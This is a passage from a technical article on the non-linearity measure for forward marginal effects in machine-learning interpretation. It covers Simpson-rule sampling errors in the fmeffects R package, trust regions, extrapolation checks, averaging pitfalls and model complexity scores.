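Patients A and B have the same bend and the same absolute errors, but A passes a threshold of 0.9 and B fails it. Patient C also passes, although interpolation gives a five-year rise of 20 points and the model predicts 15. If a difference of five points could change a treatment decision, the FME is most likely to mislead in C's case, even though B has by far the lowest score.

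The root-mean-square gap is the square root of (I), with the length factor omitted, so it needs only the predictions already used for the NLM. The largest gap is better at revealing narrow spikes, if the analyst evaluates the model at enough points to find them. With either figure, a doctor can set a tolerance in percentage points of risk, which is easier to justify than a threshold on the NLM. The NLM is still useful for comparing steps whose effects differ greatly in size, or predictions in different units, where an absolute gap would be hard to interpret.

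## Computing the measure, and how coarse sampling distorts it

The integrals in the NLM have exact solutions for parabolas and single jumps because those curves have formulas. A trained model usually has no convenient formula for its predictions along a step. Software has to estimate the integrals from predictions at particular points, so the score depends on how many points it uses. The R package *fmeffects* uses four by default, which can be few enough to give the score the wrong sign for a tree model.

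### The algorithm in fmeffects

For each case, the package works through four steps:

1. It predicts at several points on the path and combines the results into an estimate of the mean prediction.
2. It predicts at the same points again, subtracts the height of the secant from each prediction, squares the differences and integrates them to get (I).
3. It does the same with the mean prediction in place of the secant to get (II).
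4. It returns 1 − (I)/(II).

All three integrals use Simpson's 3/8 rule. For a function g on an interval from a to b, the rule is

∫ g(t) dt ≈ (b − a)/8 · [g(a) + 3g((2a + b)/3) + 3g((a + 2b)/3) + g(b)]

This is the area under the cubic curve that passes through four equally spaced points of g, so the rule is exact when g is a polynomial of degree three or less. The composite version divides the step into n equal subintervals, applies the rule to each and adds the results.

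The user sets n with the argument `nlm.intervals`. According to the package manual, *Model-Agnostic Interpretations with Forward Marginal Effects* (Löwe and Scholbeck), the default is 1 in version 0.1.4, built in May 2026, and more intervals take longer but give a more accurate NLM. The default was already 1 in an early version of the package, which Löwe (2022) described in a bachelor's thesis, *fme*. The default matters because users tend to keep it. Löwe and colleagues use it to compute the NLMs in their bicycle examples, and the package's online tutorial, fmeffects, uses it too.

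### What four points can show

With one subinterval, the package evaluates predictions along the path only at t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For the patient who ages from 50 to 60, these points are 50 years, 53 years and 4 months, 56 years and 8 months, and 60 years. The curve meets the secant at both ends, so the estimate of (I) depends only on the two middle predictions.

On the parabola with net change m and curvature coefficient c, the curve differs from the secant by −2c/9 at both middle points. The rule then gives

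(I) ≈ 3/8 · 2 · (2c/9)² = c²/27

(II) ≈ m²/12 + c²/108

NLM ≈ 1 − 4c² / (9m² + c²)

The exact integrals are c²/30 and m²/12 + c²/180. The rule overestimates both because squaring a parabola produces a fourth-degree polynomial, and the rule is exact only up to degree three.

Coarse sampling hardly changes the score for gentle bends. A parabola with an exact NLM of 0.90 gets 0.89, and the logistic step from X = −5 to X = 0 gets 0.66 instead of 0.67. The estimate is also correct for a parabola whose exact score is 0. Below 0, the error grows, and a symmetric arch, with m = 0, gets −3 instead of −5. No shape can score below −3 with one subinterval, so differences between strongly negative scores from the package partly reflect the limits of the sampling.

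A score from four points can be high even if the predictions between those points are far from the secant, because it requires only that the two middle predictions lie near it. Suppose the patient's predicted risk follows the secant plus a wave of 3 · sin(3πt) percentage points. The risk climbs to 23.8% before the patient turns 52, drops to 19.5% at 55, rises to 27.2% at 58 years and 4 months, and then ends at 25%. The wave is zero at all four sampled points, so the package would report an NLM of exactly 1, although the true value is 0.27.

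### A single jump

The errors are larger and more common for trees. For example, if the prediction jumps three tenths of the way through the step, at s = 0.3, the sampled predictions are 0, 1, 1 and 1 times the jump. A jump anywhere else in the first third would give the same samples. From them, the package estimates (I) as 5/24 and (II) as 7/64, in units of the squared jump, and the NLM as −0.90. The exact NLM is +0.41, so someone using 0 as the bound for severe non-linearity would wrongly classify this step as severe.

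A jump in the last third gives the same −0.90 by symmetry, and a jump anywhere in the middle third gives 0.67. The default setting can return only these two scores for a single jump inside one of the thirds. The table applies this to the hypothetical model in which risk jumps at age 57.

| Age at start | Fraction of step before the jump | Exact NLM | NLM with one subinterval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
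| 50 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.90 |
| 48 | 0.90 | −1.70 | −0.90 |
| 47 years and 1 month | 0.99 | −38.3 | −0.90 |

The error can go in either direction. The score is much too low for the patient aged 50 and too high for the two youngest patients.

### Why the rule suits forests badly

Simpson's rules are efficient for smooth functions because a cubic follows a smooth function closely over a short interval. *Peano-like bounds for some Newton-Cotes formulae* bounds the error of the 3/8 rule by (Γ − γ)/384 · (b − a)³, where Γ and γ are upper and lower bounds on the function's second derivative. Cutting the step into n subintervals divides this bound by n², so doubling n reduces it to a quarter. The error falls faster for smoother functions. For the parabola, each doubling of n divides the error in (I) by 16.

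This bound does not apply at a jump, where there is no second derivative. *Numerous approximations of Riemann-Stieltjes double integrals* (2016) includes a weaker bound that covers jumps, which Dragomir proved in 1999 for the related 1/3 rule. It limits the error to one third of the interval's length times the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. For the 3/8 rule the fraction is 5/24, and a jump just before t = 1/3 can bring the error arbitrarily close to that limit. With n subintervals, a single jump can therefore shift the estimated mean prediction by up to 5/(24n) of its height, so doubling n only halves the maximum shift.

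For the patient aged 50, the rule gives a mean prediction of 20.6%, but the true mean is 21.5%. The estimates of (I) and (II) have the same kind of error, and dividing one by the other can magnify it.

A random forest averages many trees, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the predictions rise in ten equal, evenly spaced jumps, one subinterval gives 0.99, which is correct. With three such jumps, all four sampled points fall on the secant, and the package would report 1 instead of 0.91. The default is likely to work well when many small jumps are spread over the step and badly when a few large ones dominate, but the four predictions alone don't show which is the case.

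Using more points helps, but switching to another rule does not help much either. Scholbeck and colleagues mention Gaussian quadrature as an option, but its accuracy also depends on smoothness. A cruder method gives equal weight to the midpoints of four equal parts of the step. For the jump at age 57, it gives an NLM of 0.25 from six predictions, including the two ends, while the 3/8 rule with two subintervals gives 0.22 from seven.

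For tree models, an analyst who can read the split values from the trees can compute both integrals exactly. The prediction can change only where the path crosses a split, and the path crosses a split on feature j at value v when t = (v − xⱼ)/hⱼ. Sorting the crossings between 0 and 1 divides the path into stretches where the prediction is constant, so one prediction per stretch is enough. However, this method requires access to the trees, whereas the NLM otherwise needs only the model's predictions.

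### Doubling the subintervals

The package returns a score without an error estimate, so checking its accuracy is up to the user. The simplest check is to double `nlm.intervals` until the score stops changing. The table shows the results for a symmetric arch and for the 50-year-old patient whose risk jumps at age 57.

| Subintervals | Different points on the path | NLM of the arch | NLM of the jump |
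|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.00 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 7 | −4.80 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 13 | −4.99 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 25 | −5.00 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 49 | −5.00 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 97 | −5.00 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 193 | −5.00 | 0.41 |
| Exact | | −5.00 | 0.41 |

The arch's score is accurate to two decimal places with eight subintervals. The jump needs many more, and its score overshoots before it settles, so one small change between two rows is weak evidence of convergence. It is safer to require two small changes in a row. With a tolerance of 0.05, this rule would stop the check at 32 subintervals, with a score of 0.40. The tolerance should be tighter if the score is close to a cut-off the analyst plans to use. For example, a score that moves between 0.88 and 0.91 has not converged well enough for a cut-off of 0.9.

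Doubling the number of subintervals would reveal the wave from the earlier example, since its score with two subintervals is 0.25, but it can still miss a narrow feature. Suppose the one-month spike from the previous section, five points above the secant, comes just after the patient's 53rd birthday. None of the points used with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 subintervals fall in that month. The score is 1 every time, so an analyst would reasonably stop there, although the exact value is 0.91.

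More sophisticated integrators, which add points where the function seems difficult to integrate, have the same weakness. R Documentation's *integrate*, the help page for R's integration function, states that results "may be seriously wrong" for functions that are constant over nearly all their range. The squared deviation from the secant is such a function here, because it is zero except during that one month. Adding randomly placed points avoids checking the same regular grid each time, but the analyst is likely to find so narrow a spike only by using a dense set of points or the split values themselves.

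### Model calls and computing time

Löwe's thesis gives a count of 4n evaluations of the prediction function for each of the three integrals, or 12n in total. The package's current source code makes 20n calls for each case, with 12n for (I), 4n for the mean and 4n for (II). Integral (I) takes more calls because, each time the code evaluates the squared deviation from the secant, it predicts at the current point and then again at both ends of the step to reconstruct the secant. With the default of one subinterval, the package calls the model 20 times to get four different predictions.

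For all 731 days in the bicycle data, this amounts to 14,620 calls at the default setting and about 468,000 with 32 subintervals. The FMEs take only two calls for the whole data set, because the package passes all rows to the model at once. In the bicycle example in Löwe's thesis, the NLMs took over 99% of the computing time even with one subinterval. The package computes NLMs only on request and spreads the work over several processor cores.

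Much of this computation is avoidable. Neighbouring subintervals share an end point, so n subintervals have only 3n + 1 different points, and all three integrals can use the same predictions. An analyst could put the path points for every case into a single table and call the model once. With 16 subintervals, the table for the bicycle data would have 35,819 rows, a modest number for most models. Doubling n keeps all the old points, so a convergence check can reuse every earlier prediction.

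An analyst can also save time by computing all scores with a few subintervals, then refining only those near the threshold and those with an FME large enough to influence a decision. For trees, this first pass should use more than one subinterval, because a single subinterval, the default, can give a score of 1 to a step that is far from straight.

### Flat paths

On a flat path, the ratio (I)/(II) in the NLM is 0/0. The package code that computes the NLM doesn't guard against this and returns 1 − (I)/(II), which R evaluates to NaN ("not a number"). Someone who read only that code would conclude that flat paths break the measure.

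The calling code, *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*, prevents a division by zero by skipping cases with an FME of exactly zero. It leaves their NLMs missing and ignores them when it averages the scores. This rule is enough because if the FME is not zero, the predictions at the two ends differ. Both ends are among the sampled points, so the estimate of (II) must be positive, with a value of at least FME²/(16n).

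However, the rule tests for exact equality, so rounding error can make it fail. A smooth model may return two predictions that should be identical but differ in the sixteenth digit, and the package then computes a score for that error.

A better test would use the spread of all the sampled predictions. If the predictions differ by less than a tolerance, such as 0.01 percentage points of risk, the analyst can label the path "flat" and report no NLM. An arch that rises by several points and comes back down, which the package currently skips, would then get a score.

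## Choosing the step size and finding where the effect stays linear

An NLM applies to one step only. For the same patient, it can be near 1 for a two-year increase in age and negative for a twenty-year increase. An analyst can fix the step size in advance and check its NLM, or search for all the step sizes over which the model is close to linear.

### Grounds for a step size

The step size should ideally suit the question someone wants to answer. Scholbeck and colleagues use body weight as an example. One kilogram is a natural increment because people state their weight in kilograms, but losing 1 kg may hardly affect a patient's health, so a doctor deciding whether to recommend weight loss might learn more from a step of 5 kg. When there is no natural unit or specific question, they suggest a step of one unit of the feature as recorded, or one based on the feature's spread, such as one standard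 deviation or a percentage of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values).

Basing the step size on a feature's spread makes features with different units easier to compare, but the step size then depends on the sample. If the standard deviation of age is 8 years at one hospital and 16 at another, the same patient gets a different step size at each hospital, and usually a different NLM, even with the same model.

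Software defaults for the step size are set for convenience. According to its online tutorial, the fmeffects package computes its overview of average effects with a step of 1 for numerical features, or 0.01 if the feature's range is smaller than 1. In the bicycle data, this means steps of one degree of temperature, one percentage point of humidity and one month. Löwe and colleagues list the choice of step size among the limitations of FMEs. They allow for exploring several sizes but recommend reasoning beforehand about which ones to use.

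### The local linear trust region

The local linear trust region is the set of step sizes from one point whose NLM is at or above a chosen threshold. To find it, the analyst tries many steps in both directions, computes the FME and NLM of each, and keeps those that meet the threshold. Scholbeck and colleagues again use 0.9, which they call debatable. At that threshold, if the prediction function has a single smooth bend over the step, the linear estimate of the change at the halfway point can still be off by a quarter.

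The function f(x) = x² shows what such a region looks like. From x = 1, the predictions along a step of size h are

f(1 + th) = 1 + 2h · t + h² · t²

This is the parabola from earlier sections, with m = 2h + h² and c = h². Its NLM is at least 0.9 when |c| is no more than 0.504 times |m|, which here means

|h| / |2 + h| ≤ 0.504

Upward steps pass up to a size of about 2.03 and downward steps up to about 0.67, so the region extends from x = 0.33 to x = 3.03. It is lopsided because the NLM depends on the relative change in slope. On a parabola, a step passes if the slope has the same sign at both ends and is at most 3.03 times as steep at one end as at the other. The slope of x² is 2x, so it changes by a factor of about three whether x rises from 1 to 3 or falls from 1 to 0.33.

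The threshold has a large influence on the result:

| Threshold | Largest upward step from x = 1 | Largest downward step from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 2.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

At a threshold of 0.6, an upward step of any length would pass, because the NLM never falls below 0.625 in that direction. An analyst who reports a trust region should therefore state the threshold.

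The prediction function stays close to the secant over each step that passes, but these secants have different slopes. The average effect is 1.33 per unit over the longest downward step and 4.03 per unit over the longest upward step, so no single slope describes the whole region. A step from one end of the region to the other, from 0.33 to 3.03, has an NLM of 0.75 and would fail.

The region can also have gaps. For f(x) = x + 0.5 · sin(2πx), starting at x = 0, a step of 0.2 has an NLM of 0.96, a step of 1 has −1.54, and a step of 5 has 0.94. The step of 5 passes because the sine wave is small compared with a rise of five units. Reporting only the largest passing step would wrongly suggest that all shorter steps pass too. It is safer to report the whole set of passing steps, or only the part that extends from zero to the first failure.

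If the step someone cares about lies outside the region, the analyst can often split it. On x², the step from 1 to 4 has an FME of 15 and an NLM of 0.86. Splitting it at 2 gives two steps, each with an NLM of 0.96, whose FMEs of 3 and 12 add up to 15. For a patient, a doctor could likewise report one effect for the first few years and another for the rest.

For a single feature, all the steps lie on the same ICE curve, so the search needs only one fine grid of predictions to score every candidate step size.

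### What happens as the step shrinks

A smooth function looks straight at close range, so shrinking the step usually raises the score. If f′ is the slope at the starting point, f″ is the rate at which the slope changes there, and f′ is not zero, then for small steps

NLM ≈ 1 − (h · f″ / f′)² / 10

Halving the step cuts the measure's distance from 1 to about a quarter of its previous value. For x² at x = 1, the measure is approximately 1 − h²/10, where h is the step, so a step of 0.1 gives about 0.999.

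A high score for a very small step is almost worthless as evidence. With a smooth model, an analyst who keeps shrinking the step until the NLM passes 0.9 will succeed for nearly every patient, even if the model is strongly curved over any change that matters to a doctor. The analyst learns more by finding how long the step can be before the NLM falls below 0.9, or by choosing the step first and accepting whatever score it gets.

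Smooth functions are an exception at turning points. At an ordinary minimum or maximum, the slope is zero but f″ is not, so the function's change over a short step t is close to m · t², and the NLM approaches 0.625 instead of 1 as the step shrinks. For x² at x = 0, the NLM is exactly 0.625 for every step, so the trust region at a threshold of 0.9 is empty. For x⁴, which has a flatter minimum at x = 0, the NLM there is −0.56 at every step size. Close to a turning point, the trust region exists but is small. From x = 0.01 on x², the longest upward step that meets the threshold is 0.02.

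In a tree model, a short enough step usually stays on a flat stretch, where the NLM is undefined. For the 50-year-old whose predicted risk jumps at age 57, this happens with steps of less than seven years. The NLM is −1.05 for a step of eight years, 0.41 for ten years, 0.67 for 14 years and 0.53 for 20 years, and it does not exceed 0.9 for any step.

With more jumps, long steps can pass when short ones fail, since three evenly spaced jumps are enough for an NLM of 0.91. A search that starts with short steps and stops at the first failure would miss these long steps. For a tree or a random forest, the analyst should search the full range of plausible steps and report both the shortest and the longest that pass.

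### A single wine

Scholbeck and colleagues demonstrate the search on data about 4,898 Portuguese white wines. They trained a support vector machine to predict how tasters rate a wine on a scale from 1 to 10, using characteristics such as its pH and alcohol content. The average effect of alcohol on the predicted rating was close to zero, at about 0.06.

They then picked one wine with 10.7% alcohol and varied only its alcohol content. For each step size, they plotted the FME and the NLM, and greyed out steps with an NLM below 0.9. The wine's predicted rating changed considerably with its alcohol content, even though the average effect was negligible. Some steps had an NLM of at least 0.9.

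The example gives a good reason to look at individual wines, but finding a trust region is weak evidence of linearity. A support vector machine of this type has a smooth prediction function, so some short steps were bound to count as linear unless the wine was at a turning point. A winemaker needs to know whether the region includes a change worth making, such as one percentage point of alcohol.

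The data also limit the step size. Alcohol content ranged from 8.0% to 14.2%, so only steps between −2.7 and +3.5 percentage points keep this wine within the observed values.

### Steps that leave the data

A model extrapolates when it predicts in an area where it had little or no training data. The FME is still exact there, but the prediction function may have a shape that the data don't support.

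Scholbeck and colleagues use a random forest to show what happens when a step leaves the training data. They drew x uniformly at random between −5 and 5, set y to x² plus random noise, trained the forest to predict y, and computed FMEs for a step of 1. Every step that starts above 4 ends outside the training data, and the FMEs for those starting points follow a completely different pattern from the rest.

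This happens because a forest has no splits above the largest training value, so its prediction stays constant there at roughly 25. The true effect of the step is 2x + 1, which rises from 9 at x = 4 to 11 at x = 5, but the forest's FME falls from about 9 to about zero. A reader who trusted these numbers would conclude that the effect of x disappears where it is largest.

The NLM must be paired with a separate extrapolation check. The forest's curve bends at the edge of the data, which can lower the score, but a linear regression has an NLM of 1 for any step with a non-zero effect, even one that raises a patient's age to 150. A trust region can therefore extend far beyond the data. In the workflow proposed by Scholbeck and colleagues, the analyst checks for extrapolation before computing any effects, and either shortens the steps that fail or removes those cases.

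The R package offers one such check, the envelope, which excludes a case if the step takes any feature outside its observed range. When Löwe and colleagues raised the temperature by 5 degrees, the check removed 48 of the 731 days, which were necessarily among the warmest. Lowering humidity by 10 percentage points removed only one day. When they combined both changes with a drop in wind speed of 5 miles per hour, the check removed 117 days. Averages for different step sizes can therefore cover different days, so part of the difference between them may come from the exclusions.

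Users have to request the check, because its default is "none", according to the package manual on R-universe, a site that hosts R packages. Without it, the only safeguard in the source file, *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*, is that a step must be smaller than the feature's whole range. If the patients are between 20 and 90 years old, the package would accept a step of 60 years for a 50-year-old. The same file shows that the check uses only the data set the user passes in, which need not be the training data. If an analyst passes in a subgroup, the check uses that subgroup's narrower ranges.

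### What the envelope misses

The envelope check examines each feature separately, so it can't detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose body weight and waist circumference have a correlation of 0.9, and a patient is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both. The analyst lowers the weight by three standard deviations and leaves the waist unchanged. Both values are still within their observed ranges, so the patient passes the check, but hardly anyone in the training data has such a low weight with such a large waist.

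Ecologists face the same problem when they apply a model to new environments. The help page for the R function *ExDet* distinguishes univariate extrapolation, where a single variable is out of range, from combinatorial extrapolation, where each variable is in range but the combination is new. Another R help page, *Identify environments requiring extrapolation*, describes how to find new combinations with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of the data while accounting for correlations. In the example, the change increases the patient's distance from 1.5 to 6.7, although each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean both before and after.

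The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single cloud. A more flexible option, which Scholbeck and colleagues describe in an appendix, is a risk score that Giles Hooker proposed in 2004:

R(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + P(x))

P(x) is the density of the data at x, and U(x) is the density if the data were spread evenly over the same range of values. A score above 0.5 means the data are sparser at x than they would be if spread evenly, and Hooker classifies such points as extrapolation. Since P is unknown, the analyst adds artificial, evenly distributed points to the real data and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. With many features, the artificial points leave most of the space empty and the classifier performs poorly. Hooker addresses this with a classification tree that uses the expected number of artificial points in each region instead of a random sample.

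An analyst who uses a density-based check should apply it to every point at which the NLM evaluates the model, because points between the two ends of a step can fall where there are no training data. Suppose the training data combine one study of patients aged 20 to 40 with another of patients aged 60 to 80. A step from 38 to 62 starts and ends at ages the studies covered, so its FME uses two well-supported predictions. But its NLM depends mostly on predictions for ages 40 to 60, where the model had no data. For the envelope, checking the two ends is enough, because if both are within the observed ranges, so is every point on the straight path between them.

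## Averaging the measure over a data set and scoring a whole model

A hospital that applies a risk model to thousands of patients can't look at every NLM separately. The obvious summary is the average NLM (ANLM), the mean of the scores of n cases that all take the same step:

ANLM = (NLM₁ + NLM₂ + … + NLMₙ) / n

Scholbeck and colleagues report the ANLM alongside the average FME. Because both averages can hide large differences between cases, they also compute them within subgroups, as the conditional average marginal effect (cAME) and the conditional ANLM (cANLM).

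### Finding subgroups

To find subgroups, Scholbeck and colleagues fit a decision tree that predicts each case's FME from its features. Each split makes the FMEs within groups more alike, and each case ends up in exactly one final group. Their preferred algorithm, CTREE, splits a group only if the split is statistically significant in a permutation test. In the R package, users can instead request an exact number of subgroups or cap the standard deviation of the FMEs within each, according to the manual by Löwe and Scholbeck.

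In the white wine data, the average change in predicted rating was about zero when the pH was raised by 0.3. A tree with one split divided the wines by alcohol content. Predicted ratings rose by 0.12 on average for wines with up to 11.4% alcohol and fell by 0.39 on average for stronger wines. Scholbeck and colleagues repeated the search on 500 random samples of the data and got the same split every time. Such stability is not guaranteed, and Löwe and colleagues list the high variance of tree-based subgroups as a limitation.

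The tree groups cases by FME, so the NLMs within a subgroup can still differ widely. In the hypothetical model with a jump at age 57, all patients aged between 47 and 57 have the same FME for a ten-year step, so separating them would not make their FMEs more similar. Their NLMs, however, range from 0.67 to far below zero. The cANLM is therefore close to almost none of their NLMs, even though the cAME equals every patient's FME.

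### Two simulations

Scholbeck and colleagues first tested the averages on their one-feature function, which is a straight line below zero and a sine wave above it. They drew x uniformly between −5 and 5 and computed FMEs and NLMs directly from the function for a step of 2. From x = −3, the FME is 2 and the NLM is 1, so the effect grows in proportion to the distance moved.

On the sine wave, a step of 2 covers almost two thirds of a full cycle. The exact NLM ranges from −3.82 to 0.87 depending on where in the cycle the step starts, so no step reaches a threshold of 0.9. If the starting points are spread evenly over one cycle, the ANLM is −0.85, although 44% of the scores are positive.

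In a second version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, trained a support vector machine and excluded starting points above 3 because steps from those points would have gone outside the data. This model curved where the true relationship was straight, and even slight curvature lowers the NLM there. The true rise over a step is 2, and a smooth bend that moves the midpoint by 0.25 reduces the score from 1 to 0.90.

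The other test was Friedman's regression problem, in which the outcome depends on only five of the ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

Scholbeck and colleagues trained their support vector machine on 1,000 noise-free points. For a step of 0.1, the true effects are 1 for x₄ and 0.5 for x₅. The model's average effects were 0.92 and 0.46, and the NLMs correctly indicated strong linearity.

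Both average effects are 8% too small. The NLM does not depend on the scale of the predictions, so an ANLM near 1 is no evidence that the effects are the right size.

For x₆, which has no effect, the average FME was approximately zero, and any NLMs describe only small fluctuations in the trained model.

### Turning points, not points of inflection

Scholbeck and colleagues mistakenly attribute the low scores in Friedman's problem to "points of inflection", both for x₃ and for the sine term. At a point of inflection, a curve changes the direction in which it bends, and a smooth curve is often nearly straight there. The parabola in x₃ has no such point, and the place they identify on the sine wave, where πx₁x₂ = π/2, is a peak.

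The two kinds of point have opposite effects on the score. With x₂ fixed at 1, raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.0 approaches a real point of inflection, and the true function has an NLM above 0.999. Raising x₁ from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses the peak and gives an NLM of about −5, because the net change in the function's value is zero.

### Why the raw average misleads

A few very low scores can dominate the ANLM because the NLM has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. The table gives exact results for three examples with evenly spread starting points. For x₃, these points run from 0 to 0.9 so that each step stays within the data.

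| Example | Raw mean | Mean with negatives set to 0 | Median | Share at or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ in Friedman's function, step 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 78% |
| Sine wave, step 2 | −0.85 | 0.26 | −0.31 | 0% |
| Single jump, anywhere in the step | None | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |

For x₃, more than three quarters of the steps pass the 0.9 threshold, but steps close to the turning point lower the raw mean to 0.73. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that a typical step fails.

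The single jump has no raw mean at all. If the jump comes at fraction s of the step, the NLM is 2 − 1/(3s(1 − s)). When s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected NLM is

2 − ∫₀¹ ds / (3s(1 − s))

and this integral is infinite. For ten patients with ages evenly spaced between 47 and 57, the ANLM is −0.84. It is −2.38 for 100 patients and −3.91 for 1,000, and every further tenfold increase lowers it by about 1.5. A larger sample normally makes an average more reliable, but here it only adds patients whose step starts or ends closer to the jump. A patient one day past their 47th birthday has an NLM of about −1,216, which alone lowers the average of 1,000 patients by 1.2.

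A tree model's scores can fall without limit when some steps cross only one jump, very near one end. This cannot happen if the jumps are so close together that each step crosses several, because the predictions then always vary substantially along the step.

The R package's default setting would hide the divergence. With that setting, a single jump can score only 0.67 or −0.90, and the average over evenly spread patients is −0.38. With two subintervals, the average is −0.91. Adding more subintervals makes the individual scores more accurate, but the average keeps falling, so one could not check convergence by waiting for the ANLM to settle.

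The package also averages the FME and the NLM over different cases. The code in *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)* includes FMEs of exactly zero in the average effect but skips the NLMs for those cases. If only 20 of 100 patients cross the jump, the average effect of one point is taken over all 100, while the ANLM is averaged over only the 20. A report should therefore state how many cases received an NLM.

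### Confidence intervals

Scholbeck and colleagues propose a confidence interval for each subgroup average. For the cANLM, it is

cANLM ± t · SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the subgroup's NLMs, n is its number of cases and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval for the cAME has the same form. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed even if the individual values are not.

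An example in the 2022 preprint of their article shows both the interval and its weakness. Scholbeck and colleagues used data on Boston housing districts to compute the effect of one additional room per home on a district's median home value. The effect averaged $5,430 over all districts and $6,790 in one subgroup of 113 districts, where the cANLM was 0.93. The NLMs in that subgroup had a standard deviation of 0.33 (0.36 times their mean), which gives a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.99.

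These figures show that at least one of the 113 scores was negative, because scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.93 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.26. Most districts probably had scores very close to 1, and a few had scores far below. The interval does not show this because it is an interval for the average and is symmetric around it.

The interval is meaningless for the single jump because these scores have no finite mean, so there is no true average for it to contain. The central limit theorem does not apply either, since it requires a finite variance. A computer will still return an interval for any sample.

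Even when the theorem applies, the interval is likely to be too narrow for the cAME, because the tree splits the data to make the FMEs within each subgroup similar, and the interval is then calculated from the variation in those same FMEs. An analyst can avoid this by finding the subgroups with one half of the data and computing the averages on the other half.

The interval also treats the model as fixed. In the online tutorial for the fmeffects package, a random forest has an ANLM of 0.24 for a one-degree temperature increase on 200 days of the bicycle data. Another build of the tutorial shows 0.46 for the same code. Random forests differ from one training run to the next, which probably explains at least part of the gap, although software changes could also contribute.

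### Clipping, medians and shares

One remedy for extreme scores is clipping, or setting negative NLMs to zero before averaging. Scholbeck and colleagues do this for Friedman's problem, but their Boston average must include at least one negative score. The package's summary uses the raw scores, while some of its plots show negative scores as zero. Löwe and colleagues point out that the average in such a plot therefore differs from the one in the summary. For x₃ in Friedman's function, clipping raises the ANLM from 0.73 to 0.87, so published values are comparable only if they treat negative scores the same way.

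Clipped scores always lie between 0 and 1, so their average exists and the central limit theorem applies. But the average is still hard to interpret. For the single jump, no patient scores above 0.67, yet a reader could take the average of 0.28 to mean that the effect is partly linear or that about a quarter of the patients have linear effects.

The median and the share of cases at or above a stated threshold are better summaries. Neither depends on how low the lowest scores are, so clipping would not change the share or any median above zero. The share is also easy to interpret. If 78% of patients meet the threshold, a doctor who scales the FME in proportion is relying on an effect that is, by that standard, nearly linear for those patients.

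The share of cases that pass and the median score both have standard confidence intervals that work with skewed scores. If 78 out of 100 randomly sampled cases pass, a 95% interval for the share runs from about 69% to 85%. For the median of 113 scores, an interval with at least 95% confidence runs from the 46th lowest score to the 68th.

### Complexity scores for a whole model

An ANLM depends on the choice of feature and step, but a developer choosing between several models may want a score that depends on neither. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes two such scores, along with a count of the features a model uses. The later NLM also applies R² to a prediction function, an idea taken from this paper.

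They begin by splitting the prediction function into parts:

f(x) = average prediction + main effects + interactions

A main effect is a curve that shows how the prediction changes, on average, with one feature. It is estimated with accumulated local effects (ALE), which average small changes in prediction among cases with similar values of the feature and add them up across its range. Any part of the prediction that the main effects don't reproduce counts as interaction.

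Interaction strength is the squared error from approximating the predictions with main effects alone, divided by the predictions' total squared variation around their mean. This equals 1 − R², so a model without interactions scores 0. Main effect complexity is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's main effect with straight segments, with more weight given to features whose effects vary more. By default, each approximation must reach an R² of 0.95. A straight line scores 1.

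Molnar and colleagues applied the scores to seven types of model on four data sets. A support vector machine and a random forest had the same error when predicting the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail. The support vector machine had a main effect complexity of 1.0 and an interaction strength of 0.12, compared with 1.7 and 0.30 for the forest. They suggest that one might prefer the support vector machine because a single number can describe each of its main effects.

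However, a main effect complexity of 1 does not guarantee that the effect is a straight line. The count excludes the first constant and any slope of zero, so two flat segments also score 1. The hypothetical model with a jump at age 57 therefore gets the same score as the one with a steady rise, although halving the ten-year step halves the effect only for the steady rise. In practice, a decision tree scored 1.0 on data about superconductors, the same as linear regression.

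Interaction strength and the NLM can also lead to opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose a model predicts x₁ · x₂, and both features are independent and symmetric around zero. Each feature's effect averages to zero over the other feature, so both main effects are flat and summarize the model poorly, and the interaction strength is 1. But for any one case where x₂ is not zero, the prediction is a straight line in x₁, so a single local effect describes it perfectly and the NLM is also 1.

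How well a simple summary fits a model also depends on the range it covers. A random forest that Molnar and colleagues trained on the bicycle data had an interaction strength of only 0.06 and a main effect complexity of 1.8, so a few line segments summarise it well over the whole range of the data. Yet the tutorial's forest, trained on the same data set, had an ANLM of 0.24 for a one-degree change in temperature. Small jumps can account for most of the variation in predictions over one degree, even though they account for little of the variation between winter and summer.

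The scores are probably most useful for choosing a model. Molnar and colleagues searched for models of white wine ratings that balanced accuracy against simplicity. The most accurate, a set of boosted trees, was off by 0.41 rating points on average, with an interaction strength of 0.64 and a main effect complexity of 4.2. Among models with a main effect complexity of 1, the lowest average error was 0.58. A developer can then decide whether simpler effects are worth the loss of accuracy. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of tuning models towards several goals, includes both scores as measures of interpretability.

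Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that interaction strength combines interactions between two features with more complicated ones. *midr* (2025) describes a decomposition by Iwasawa and Matsumori that can separate the two. The analyst chooses how many features may interact, and the method finds the components that leave the smallest share of the model's variation unexplained.

### A linear substitute for the whole model

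A stricter test is to ask how well one linear function reproduces the entire model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the linearity score λ(f) as the R² between a neural network's predictions and those of a linear surrogate, a linear model trained to imitate the network:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

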